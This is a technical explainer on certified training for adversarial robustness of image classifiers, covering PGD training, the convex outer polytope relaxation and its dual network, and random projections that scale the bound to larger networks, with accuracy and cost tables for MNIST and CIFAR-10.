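# Making convex-relaxation training for certified robustness efficient enough for large datasets

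## What certified training asks of a network

Certified training methods train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can afterwards prove that no small change to a given input alters the predicted class. They are meant to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify them. Ordinary training gives almost no protection. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits in the usual way and measured an error of 1.07% on unmodified test images. When an attack could shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the range between black and white, the error rose to 81.68%.

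Researchers have proposed many defences that withstood existing attacks, but other researchers soon broke a good number of them. A proof of robustness prevents this, at least for the kind of change to the input that it covers. But Wong and Kolter's method, one of the first to give such proofs for deep networks, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, even on 28×28-pixel images.

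### Perturbation regions and margins

A network that classifies handwritten digits receives a picture of an eight as 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. It computes ten numbers called logits, one for each digit, and its predicted class is the digit with the largest logit.

An adversary may now change the picture, usually by moving each pixel up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. The set of all pictures within that limit is the perturbation region, called an ℓ∞ ball because the limit applies to the largest single change. With ε = 0.1, the region around the "eight" holds only pictures that a person would still read as an eight. It leaves out rotations and physical tricks such as the patterned glasses that have fooled face-recognition software. Wong and Kolter say that guarantees of this type do not extend to them.

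What matters for the classification is the difference between logits. Write zₜ for the logit of the true class and zⱼ for that of another class j. The margin over class j is

mⱼ = zₜ − zⱼ

and the "eight" has nine of them, one for each wrong digit. If all nine stay positive at every picture in the region, no permitted change can alter the answer. If a single margin turns negative at a single picture, that picture is an adversarial example.

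### The robust objective and its lower bound

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images as they are. (The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the robust version as a problem with two levels:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ]

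Here x is an image, y its label and L the loss. The inner maximization finds the permitted change to an image that increases the loss most. The outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If this loss gets close to zero, no attack within the region succeeds, whatever its method.

The inner maximum is hard to find because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks over the region. Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random picture in the region and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the region, and repeats. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step of this kind. PGD training runs the attack on each training image,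 replaces the image with the result, and then updates the weights as usual. This takes several times as long as ordinary training. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that, for a small digit network, each pass over the training set took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training.

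PGD visits only pictures inside the region, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the inner maximum. Nothing in the procedure limits how far below the maximum that bound may be. Gowal and colleagues attacked a seemingly robust network on an "eight" of the kind described above, at ε = 0.1, using 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. The network still labelled the worst picture they found an "eight", but exhaustive search found another picture in the same region that it labelled "two".

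Mądry and colleagues had reason to think that PGD rarely misses adversarial examples. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated ones might exist. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how often PGD fails on some small networks by computing exactly whether each test image had an adversarial example. On one digit network trained for ε = 0.1, PGD missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of the test images. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, it missed them for almost 10%. The misses were most frequent where the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the region. PGD is therefore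 a fair estimate at small ε and a poor one at large ε, and the size of its error can't be known without the exact answer.

### From margins to an upper bound on the loss

A certificate requires an upper bound on the loss that holds everywhere in the region. Certified training derives this bound from bounds on the margins.

The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Dividing through by the true class's term turns it into a function of the margins alone:

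L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), with the sum over all wrong classes j

Each margin enters through exp(−mⱼ), which shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose, then, that some procedure supplies for every wrong class a number bⱼ such that mⱼ is at least bⱼ at every picture in the region. Putting bⱼ in place of mⱼ can only make each term larger, and it follows that

maximum of L over the region ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−bⱼ))

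Wong and Kolter prove the same for any loss that falls as the margins rise and does not change when one adds a constant to all the logits. Certified training minimises the right-hand side.

Suppose there are only two wrong classes, "two" and "three", and the margins of the "eight" over them are at least 2 and 1 throughout the region. The loss is then at most log(1 + 0.135 + 0.368), or about 0.41, and the picture is certified because both bounds are positive. If the bound for "two" drops to −0.5, the bound on the loss rises to about 1.10 and the picture is no longer certified. Whenever the bound on the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the exponentials add up to less than 1, so every bⱼ must be positive. Lowering the bound on the loss during training therefore produces certificates.

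The bound can be loose for two reasons. First, each bⱼ may be well below the lowest value that the margin takes. Second, the margins may reach their lowest values at different pictures, but the formula combines these values as if one picture produced them all. A negative bⱼ therefore means only that the proof failed, not that an adversarial example exists.

### Why exact verification stays outside the training loop

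Computing the lowest value of each margin exactly would avoid the looseness, but the ReLU, the unit that most of these networks use between layers, makes this hard. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which case holds at each unit, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to minimise. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Their solver is from the satisfiability family, which searches for values that meet a list of constraints. It delays choosing between the two cases for as long as it can, and they used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

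Tjeng and colleagues went further by using mixed integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. They give a 0-or-1 variable only to each unstable ReLU, whose input could be negative or positive within the perturbation region. The solving time therefore depends much more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. One of their digit networks, trained with Wong and Kolter's method, has 4,804 ReLUs, of which on average only 121 were unstable, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. For a PGD-trained network with the same architecture, 546 units were unstable and the solver took 136 seconds.

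Even the lower figure is far too high for a training loop. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processor cores to verify the 10,000 test images. The training set is six times larger, so a single pass over it would take about sixty hours, compared with a second or two for ordinary training on a graphics card. More processors would help, since the images can be verified independently, but every weight update invalidates the earlier results, so all the images must be verified again. This estimate is also for a favourable case, a network that certified training had already made easy to verify.

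Solvers have improved greatly since. The leading ones combine fast bounds with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards whole groups of them once a quick bound shows they contain no counterexample. They still take minutes per question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that allow six hours for a whole benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per question for a hundred questions. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found it infeasible to run a complete verifier on every training configuration they wanted to compare, so they used a faster bound during their search. Exact verification is therefore suited to the finished network, while the bounds bⱼ used during training have to come from an approximation that errs only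 on the safe side, such as linear relaxation, which encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines.

### Measuring accuracy

Papers in this literature commonly report three measures. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly when a particular attack perturbs them to cause errors. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies every image in the perturbation region correctly.

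They must fall in that order. The unmodified image belongs to its own region, so an image that the network gets wrong from the start counts as a success for the attack. And an image with a valid proof cannot yield to any attack. The true robust accuracy, which in general nobody knows, lies between the second measure and the third. For four of their digit networks Tjeng and colleagues worked it out, which makes the whole order visible:

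| ε | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | True robust accuracy | Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

Each row shows a separate network trained with Wong and Kolter's method for that ε. Within a row, the last two columns give certified accuracy for the same weights under two verifiers, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At ε = 0.4, certified accuracy is 13.5 percentage points higher with the exact solver than with the bound used in training.

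The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be far wider for PGD-trained networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on a seven-layer convolutional network. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, PGD training gave 99.43% standard accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under attack, but roughly zero certified accuracy. Interval bound propagation (IBP), a certified training method, gave slightly lower standard accuracy (98.54%) and similar accuracy under attack (94.30%), but its certified accuracy was 93.80%.

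The "roughly zero" figure comes from a test on only the first ten images. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each, and it certified none of them. This shows that the network is hard to verify, but it may well be robust on most images. Tjeng and colleagues did certify 92.79% of the test images at ε = 0.1 on the much smaller PGD-trained network mentioned above. PGD training does not make a network easier to verify, and verification becomes infeasible as networks grow.

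Certified training also lowers standard accuracy on harder images. On small colour photographs with ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 88.67% standard accuracy after PGD training and 67.49% after IBP training.

### The datasets

Nearly all the results on the cost of certified training come from a handful of image collections.

| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Training images |
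|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million |
| Full ImageNet | usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million |

The customary ε is smaller for harder images. On MNIST it ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. On CIFAR-10 it is 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file, and on the ImageNet variants it is 1/255. With ordinary training, Gowal and colleagues' network reached a standard error of 48.84% on downscaled ImageNet, but PGD raised its error to 100% even at ε = 1/255. PGD training reduced the error under attack to 70.03%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an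 error of 99.9%.

Computing a certificate is more sensitive to image size and the number of classes than ordinary training, where larger images mainly mean more arithmetic in each pass through the network and the number of classes hardly matters. In Wong and Kolter's method, computing the bounds takes the equivalent of one extra input for every value in the image, and more for the unstable ReLUs deeper in the network, which also increase in number as images grow. The number of classes sets the number of margins, which is nine for MNIST and 999 for ImageNet. Going from MNIST to downscaled ImageNet means about 16 times as many values per image and 111 times as many margins, on a training set about twenty times larger. For full-size ImageNet images, Wong and Kolter called the direct computation "completely infeasible".

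## Why the first convex-relaxation method was so expensive

Wong and Kolter bound each margin with a linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, and they found a way to compute the bound without running a solver. This takes about as much computation for one margin as one pass through the network. Most of the computation goes into finding the lower and upper limits on each hidden unit's input that are needed to set up the linear program, and even a small image network has thousands of hidden units.

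### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU whose input z stays between l and u over the perturbation region. If u is at most zero, the output is always zero, and if l is at least zero, the output always equals z. In both cases the unit is linear and needs no approximation. In an unstable ReLU, l is negative and u is positive, so the graph of the output a against z has a bend at zero. The relaxation lets the pair (z, a) lie anywhere in a triangle around that bent line:

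a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph, so no convex relaxation based only on l and u can be tighter. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used the same three constraints inside an exact verifier to discard large groups of cases early. Wong and Kolter dropped the search through cases and kept only the relaxation.

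A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show what this loses. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, so that the unmodified input is (0, 0) and ε is 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, margin = 3.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

When both ReLUs are on, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, its output is also at most 2. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1.5.

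Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so both units are unstable and the upper line for each is (z + 2)/2. The two relaxed outputs add up to at most (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, which equals x₁ + 2 and cannot exceed 3, so the relaxation proves a margin of at least 0.5. The relaxed minimum occurs, for example, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where each ReLU outputs 1 but the triangle allows 1.5.

The proof succeeds here because the true minimum is far enough above zero. If the 3.5 were 2.5, the true minimum would be 0.5 and the input would still be safe, but the relaxation would give a lower bound of −0.5, which is too low to prove it.

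### The dual network

Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program with one variable for each activation in the network. A solver can handle one such program, but training requires one for each image and each wrong class, or 540,000 for a single pass over the MNIST training set. The programs also change after every batch, because the weights do.

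Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using duality. Each linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the minimum of the first, so they only need to write down one reasonable solution of the dual. They show that the permitted solutions have the form of a network that runs backwards, which they call the dual network. It is almost identical to the backpropagation that ordinary training uses to compute gradients.

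The computation starts with the margin's coefficients on the outputs of the last ReLU layer. To go back through a ReLU layer, it multiplies the coefficient of each unit by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by the slope u/(u − l) if it is unstable. To go back through a layer of weights, it multiplies by the transposed weight matrix. At the end there is one coefficient cᵢ for each input value xᵢ, and the bound on the margin is

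B + Σ cᵢxᵢ − ε Σ |cᵢ| + Σ lₖ · max(0, −dₖ)

B is the total contribution of the biases. The next two terms give the lowest value that a linear function with coefficients cᵢ can take over the perturbation region. The final sum runs over the unstable units, where dₖ is the coefficient of unit k after multiplication by the slope. This sum accounts for the height of the upper line at z = 0, and it can only lower the bound because lₖ is negative.

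In the example, both ReLU outputs have a coefficient of −1, which the slope of 1/2 turns into −1/2. Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives coefficients of −1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The bound is 3.5 + 0 − 1 − 2 = 0.5, the same value that the full linear program gives.

The two values do not always agree. When a ReLU output has a positive coefficient, the worst case is a low output, so the bound needs a line below the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best choice depends on the image and the class. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) everywhere. Each unit then has the same slope whatever the sign of its coefficient, which makes the whole backward pass linear but may loosen the bound. To measure how much, they solved the linear programs exactly for their digit network and found the dual bound very close to the optimum after certified training. The gap was much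 wider for random and ordinarily trained networks.

### Limits for the hidden units

The slopes depend on l and u, which still have to be computed. This is easy for the first hidden layer, where a unit's input can differ from its value on the unmodified image by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In deeper layers, each ReLU's input is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, as the margin is, so the same bound applies. Using it once gives the lower limit, and using it again with the signs reversed gives the upper. The limits have to be computed one layer at a time, starting from the first, because those for one layer determine the slopes used for the next.

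Ehlers first computed quick bounds with interval arithmetic, then tightened them by solving two linear programs per unit. Wong and Kolter's digit network has 4,804 ReLUs, so this would take about 9,600 linear programs per image. Wong and Kolter also considered using only the faster layer-by-layer bounds, but on a random network with four hidden layers, these put one output between −11.68 and 13.47 when it actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85.

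Using the dual network directly would require a backward pass for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter instead compute the same coefficients in the forward direction, using one vector for each input value. The vector for input i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so together the vectors form an identity matrix. Passing vector i through the weights and slopes gives, at every later unit, the coefficient cᵢ that links that unit to input i.

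A single combined vector is enough to compute the bias terms and Σ cᵢxᵢ, because those are plain sums, but Σ |cᵢ| needs a separate vector for each input. For example, the unit z₂ = x₁ − x₂ has coefficients 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2. Sending the combined vector (1, 1) through it gives 0, because the coefficients cancel, so we have to send (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately. The correction for unstable units also needs separate vectors, since max(0, −dₖ) depends on the sign of each coefficient. Every unstable ReLU therefore adds another vector, which starts at its own layer and has to be passed through the rest of the network.

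### Counting the vectors

For each image, the method needs one vector per input value and one per unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter's digit network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, that each halve the image's height and width, followed by a layer of 100 units. The table applies this design to three image sizes. The ImageNet row is an extrapolation, since nobody trained that network.

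| Image | Vectors for input values | ReLUs in the network | Vectors if every ReLU is unstable | Memory for input vectors after the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | 784 | 4,804 | 5,588 | 10 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 3,072 | 6,244 | 9,316 | 50 MB |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 301,156 | 451,684 | 121 GB |

The memory figures are for a single image and assume four bytes per number. Wong and Kolter trained on batches of 50 images of digits, which multiplies the figures in the first row by 50. That gives at least 39,200 vectors and half a gigabyte after one layer, before counting later layers. Training has to keep these intermediate results until it has computed the gradients.

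In practice, the number of unstable ReLUs is much lower than the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 121 on the trained digit network, which would make roughly 900 vectors in all, though their limits were tighter than those used in training. Wong and Kolter also found, using their own limits, that more than half the units in the first layer and about 90% of those in the third were always off for a typical image. Certified training favours networks with many stable units because each one removes a source of looseness from the bound, and it also reduces the computation needed. However, the vectors for the input values are still needed, whatever the network learns.

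Each vector passes through the whole network, or through the part after its own layer, so the work it takes grows with the size of the network. If an image has twice as many values and the network twice as many units, there are about twice as many vectors and each takes twice as much work, so time and memory grow with the square of the size. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) measured this growth in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* by adding filters to a single convolutional layer while processing one MNIST-sized example at a time. The exact computation ran out of memory on a Titan X graphics card at a little over 50,000 hidden units. The residual network they trained on CIFAR-10, using an approximate bound, has 107,496 hidden units.

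### What the method achieved

Wong and Kolter trained the digit network for ε = 0.1 and obtained a standard error of 1.80% and a certified error (the share of test images that the bound fails to certify) of 5.82%. They also applied the method to Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the MNIST format), a collection of sensor readings labelled with human activities, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

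| Dataset | ε | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, certified training | Error under PGD, certified training | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activities | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The looseness of the relaxation accounts for at most the gap between the last two columns, which is small on these networks except for SVHN. The same bound certified none of the test images for the ordinarily trained image classifiers. It is tight only for networks trained to suit it. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the certified error reflects real vulnerability, because PGD finds adversarial examples for nearly as many images as the bound fails to certify. Standard error on that dataset was more than double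 that of ordinary training. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting there and suspected that the network was too small, but a larger one would have taken even more computation to train.

The MNIST run took about 5 hours for 100 epochs (passes over the training set) on one Titan X, or three minutes per epoch. Wong and Kolter estimated that this run was 100 to 1,000 times as computationally demanding as ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training of a small digit network, though on different hardware. Three minutes is 120 times as long, which agrees with the estimate. The estimate also agrees with the count of some 900 vectors per image, since a graphics card processes many vectors in parallel and training time should therefore increase by a smaller factor than the amount of work.

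The same figures roughly show why Wong and Kolter ruled out ImageNet. The extrapolated network in the first table needs 192 times as many input vectors as the MNIST network, and each vector passes through 63 times as many units. With a training set about 21 times as large, an epoch would take roughly a year and a half instead of three minutes, if the card had enough memory. They still thought the approach was more likely to scale than exact solvers, because its computation grows with the square of the network's size rather than exponentially. They suggested shrinking the images before computing the bound, using other dual bounds, or replacing the identity matrix with random projections, which estimate the sums of absolute values from a few random vectors.

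### A certificate that does not depend on the image

At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks against a bound whose computation scales very differently. They bound how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves, allowing each ReLU to be on, off or anywhere in between, even in combinations that no input produces. Finding the worst combination exactly is a hard quadratic problem, so they relax it to a semidefinite program, in which the unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The program involves only the weights, so it needs solving once for each pair of classes, or 45 times for ten digits, and the result holds for every image.

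A standard solver took about ten minutes for each of the 45 programs, or around 8 hours per network. Training avoids solving them by using the dual, as Wong and Kolter's method does, and the main computation in a training step is then finding the top eigenvector of each of nine matrices. But the derivation covers only networks with one hidden layer. With a network of 500 hidden units, Raghunathan and colleagues reached a certified error of 35% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and an error of 4.2% on unperturbed images.

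The difference between 35% and 5.82% comes more from the networks than from the bounds. When Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same 500-unit design with their method, its certified error was 26%. The semidefinite bound left 93% of the images uncertified on the network trained with linear programs, and the linear-programming bound left 99% uncertified on the network trained with the semidefinite bound. Neither bound is tighter in general. Wong and Kolter's method became the starting point for larger networks because it works at any depth and with convolutional layers.

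### Four factors in the total cost

The training cost of the convex outer polytope method is roughly a product:

vectors per bound × bounds per example × training examples × epochs

Verification after training comes on top. The dataset fixes the number of examples, which leaves four factors that a better method can reduce.

The method's computation grew quadratically with the size of the network because of the number of vectors each bound required. The bound on a single hidden unit combines one coefficient from every vector that reaches it, so on MNIST each bound uses at least 784 numbers. Estimating the bounds from a fixed number of vectors would make the computation grow linearly instead.

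Each example needs a bound on every hidden unit, and then on the margin for each wrong class. The digit network has 4,804 hidden units and only nine margins, so a method can avoid most of the work by using a faster technique, such as interval bounds, for the hidden units. ImageNet has 999 margins per image, so the margins also require substantial computation.

Every epoch repeats all of this computation, and certified training cannot easily stop early. When Wong and Kolter trained the digit network at ε = 0.1 from the beginning, it failed to converge from some random starting weights. Every run they saw fail converged when ε instead started at 0.05 and rose in equal steps over the first 50 epochs. On SVHN, they also raised ε from 0.001 to 0.01 over the first 50 of 100 epochs, so half of the training time went on perturbation regions smaller than the one they wanted to certify.

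Verification after training takes more computation because the finished network still needs a valid proof for each test image. The bound used in training can supply this proof, and it needs less memory than during training because, as Wong and colleagues point out, there are no gradients to store. An exact verifier is slower. Tjeng and colleagues needed ten hours to verify the digit network, which is of the same order as the time it took to train the network on a graphics card.

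## Random projections: estimating the bound instead of computing it

Wong and Kolter's method needs a separate vector for every input value and every unstable ReLU, because two terms in the bound depend on the sizes or signs of individual coefficients. Wong and colleagues kept the relaxation and the dual network but estimated those two terms from a fixed number of random vectors, usually 50 per layer. For a given number of layers, time and memory then grow linearly with the size of the network. This let them train networks more than ten times as large as earlier certified training had handled.

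### Estimating a norm with Cauchy noise

The term for the input values contains Σ |cᵢ|, the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. Random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution keep positive and negative coefficients from cancelling when a single vector combines them. This distribution is bell-shaped and centred on zero, with half of all draws between −1 and 1, but it produces very large values far more often than the normal distribution does. If R₁, R₂ and so on are independent draws from it, the weighted sum

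c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + …

is again a Cauchy variable, with scale Σ |cᵢ|. A scale of s means that half of all values lie between −s and s, so the median of the sum's absolute value is exactly the norm.

The signs of the coefficients don't matter because −R has the same distribution as R. The scales add because a Cauchy variable with scale s has the characteristic function (a transform of its probability distribution) exp(−s|t|). Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions, and multiplying these exponentials adds their scales. With normal noise, the squares of the coefficients would add instead, giving the ℓ2 norm.

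To use this, the method draws one random number for each input value and passes the resulting vector forward through the weights and slopes. Every later unit receives the sum of these random numbers weighted by its own coefficients, so the same random vectors can be used for the whole network. After r such passes, the median of the r absolute values at a unit estimates that unit's norm.

In the example network of the previous section, a random pair (R₁, R₂) reaches the hidden units as R₁ + R₂ and R₁ − R₂. The slopes of 1/2 and the final weights of −1 turn these into −R₁ at the margin, whose coefficients are (−1, 0). Suppose five draws of R₁ are 0.4, −2.7, 1.1, −0.8 and 9.5. The median absolute value is 1.1, close to the true norm of 1, while the mean is 2.9. More draws would not make the mean reliable, because the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean, as Li, Hastie and Church point out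 in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1*.

Li and colleagues also give the median's standard deviation, which for large r is π/(2√r) times the true norm, or about 22% of it for 50 projections. With 20 or fewer projections, the median also noticeably overestimates the norm on average. Neither error depends on the number of coefficients, so an image with 150,528 values needs no more projections than a digit image with 784.

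The correction for unstable ReLUs, Σ lₖ · max(0, −dₖ), splits into two parts that the same machinery can handle. Since max(0, −d) equals (|d| − d)/2 and every lₖ in the sum is negative,

Σ lₖ · max(0, −dₖ) = −½ (Σ |lₖdₖ| + Σ lₖdₖ)

The plain sum needs one extra vector. The method estimates the other part, an ℓ1 norm, by starting r new Cauchy vectors at the ReLU layer, with each entry multiplied by lₖ and the entries for stable units set to zero. In the example, lₖ is −2 and dₖ is −1/2 for both units, so both products are 1 and the correction is −½ (2 + 2) = −2, as before.

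The input and each ReLU layer need their own set of random vectors. The digit network has three ReLU layers, so using 50 projections takes 200 vectors in all, whereas the exact computation uses 784 for the input alone. The same design on CIFAR-10 also needs 200, compared with at least 3,072 for the exact computation. Training also uses less memory during backpropagation, because only the median entry passes on a gradient.

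### Why an estimate cannot certify

Suppose the projections in the example estimate the two norms as 1.1 and 1.6, when the true values are 1 and 2. The estimated bound on the margin is 3.5 − 1.1 − ½ (1.6 + 2) = 0.6, while the exact bound is 0.5. If the constant were 2.95 instead of 3.5, the exact bound would be −0.05 and the estimate +0.05, so the estimate would "certify" an input that the relaxation cannot prove safe. If the estimate of a norm in a hidden layer is too low, the limits l and u are too narrow, and the triangle built from them may leave out values that the ReLU can take.

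Training can tolerate such errors because the weights respond to an average over many noisy steps. Wong and colleagues return to the exact bound to certify the finished network. The computation this requires still grows quadratically, so it may be possible to train a network that is too large to certify this way.

For that case they describe a certificate that holds with high probability, using another estimator from Li and colleagues. This estimator is the geometric mean, which multiplies the r absolute values together and takes the r-th root. Li and colleagues derived explicit limits on how often it underestimates the norm by a given fraction t. Dividing the estimate by 1 − t gives an upper bound on the norm with a known probability of failure.

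Wong and colleagues work this out for the digit network, where one certificate depends on 6,572 estimates that must all hold. To keep the total probability of failure below 1%, each estimate may fail with a probability of only about 1.5 in a million. A single estimator would need a large t to achieve this, which would make the bound loose, so they take the largest of ten independent estimators. That maximum is too low only if all ten are too low, so each estimator may fail 26% of the time, and 200 projections with t = 0.22 are enough.

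Estimating the bound isn't worthwhile on MNIST. Ten estimators of 200 projections each use 2,000 random vectors for the input, more than the 784 that give the exact answer, and each estimate is inflated by 28%. The method would be worthwhile on much larger images, because the number of estimators grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. A certificate with a hundred times as many estimates would need 14 estimators instead of ten. But the 1% chance of failure applies to each certificate separately, so about a hundred of 10,000 certificates could depend on a bound that failed.

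### Dual layers for residual networks

Wong and Kolter derived their dual network for networks that alternate linear layers and ReLUs. Residual networks, a standard design in image classification, also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Wong and colleagues extended the method to residual networks by giving each operation its own dual layer, which has a rule for carrying coefficients backwards and a term to add to the bound.

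They derive the dual layers from the Fenchel conjugate of each operation, defined for a function f as

f*(y) = the maximum over x of [xy − f(x)]

Any upper bound on the conjugate gives a valid bound on the margin, and a tighter upper bound gives a tighter margin bound. The conjugate is exact for a linear layer, and the triangle relaxation bounds it for a ReLU. Both rules are the same as in the original dual network.

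A skip connection stays in the dual network but runs in the opposite direction. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), and this output has a coefficient of 3 in the margin. The skip connection carries the 3 back to x. If the route through F contributes −1, the total coefficient of x is 2. Bounding the two routes separately would add the magnitudes, 3 + 1 = 4, and give a looser bound because it would let x take a different value on each route.

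A program can assemble these pieces for any architecture, much as deep learning software assembles gradients. Wong and colleagues also provide dual layers for hardtanh, an activation function with a flat section at each end, and for batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer. When its statistics are held fixed, batch normalisation is linear and does not itself loosen the bound. They found it could help training converge but gave worse bounds, because it centres the ReLU inputs around zero, where the units are unstable. Random projections work with any of these dual layers that are linear.

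### What the projections achieved

When Wong and colleagues tested a single layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units. With random projections, they could scale the layer to 4.2 million units, about 80 times as many. The computation time grew linearly with the number of units, reaching 0.96 seconds at that size.

They then trained three networks on CIFAR-10, each for 60 epochs, with ε rising to its target over the first 20. The small network has the same design as Wong and Kolter's digit network. The large one has four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

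| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Certified error, ε = 2/255 | Standard error, ε = 2/255 | Certified error, ε = 8/255 | Standard error, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 52.75% | 38.91% | 79.25% | 72.24% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 46.59% | 31.28% | 83.43% | 80.56% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 46.11% | 31.72% | 78.22% | 71.33% |

The best earlier certified error at ε = 2/255 was 80%, so 46.11% was a large improvement. The large network has about ten times as many units as the small one and takes about ten times as long, as expected if time grows linearly with the number of units. The residual network takes twice as long per unit, probably because it has more layers and each ReLU layer needs its own random vectors.

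Larger networks reduced certified error much less than one might hope from the timings. At ε = 2/255, the residual network, which has 17 times as many units as the small one, had a certified error about 6.6 percentage points lower. At ε = 8/255, its error was only one point lower, and the large network did worse than the small one.

Even with linear scaling, the method can be slow. In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) timed it with 50 projections against ordinary training on the same large CIFAR-10 network. A batch of 50 images took 2.157 seconds instead of 0.012, about 180 times as long. The epoch time in the table works out at only 0.466 seconds per batch, which would make the factor about 40. The two groups may have used different hardware or settings, so the overhead is uncertain, but it is large on either figure. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, memory use also rose from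 621 MB to almost 40 GB, spread over four graphics cards.

### Does estimating the bound cost accuracy?

Wong and colleagues' small MNIST network had higher error when trained with projections than with the exact bound. At ε = 0.1, certified error was 4.99% with 50 projections and 4.48% with the exact bound under their own schedule. Standard error was 1.37% with projections and 1.26% with the exact bound. Wong and colleagues write that training with projections causes no degradation compared with the previous work, and their 4.99% is better than the 5.82% certified error that Wong and Kolter had reported for the same design.

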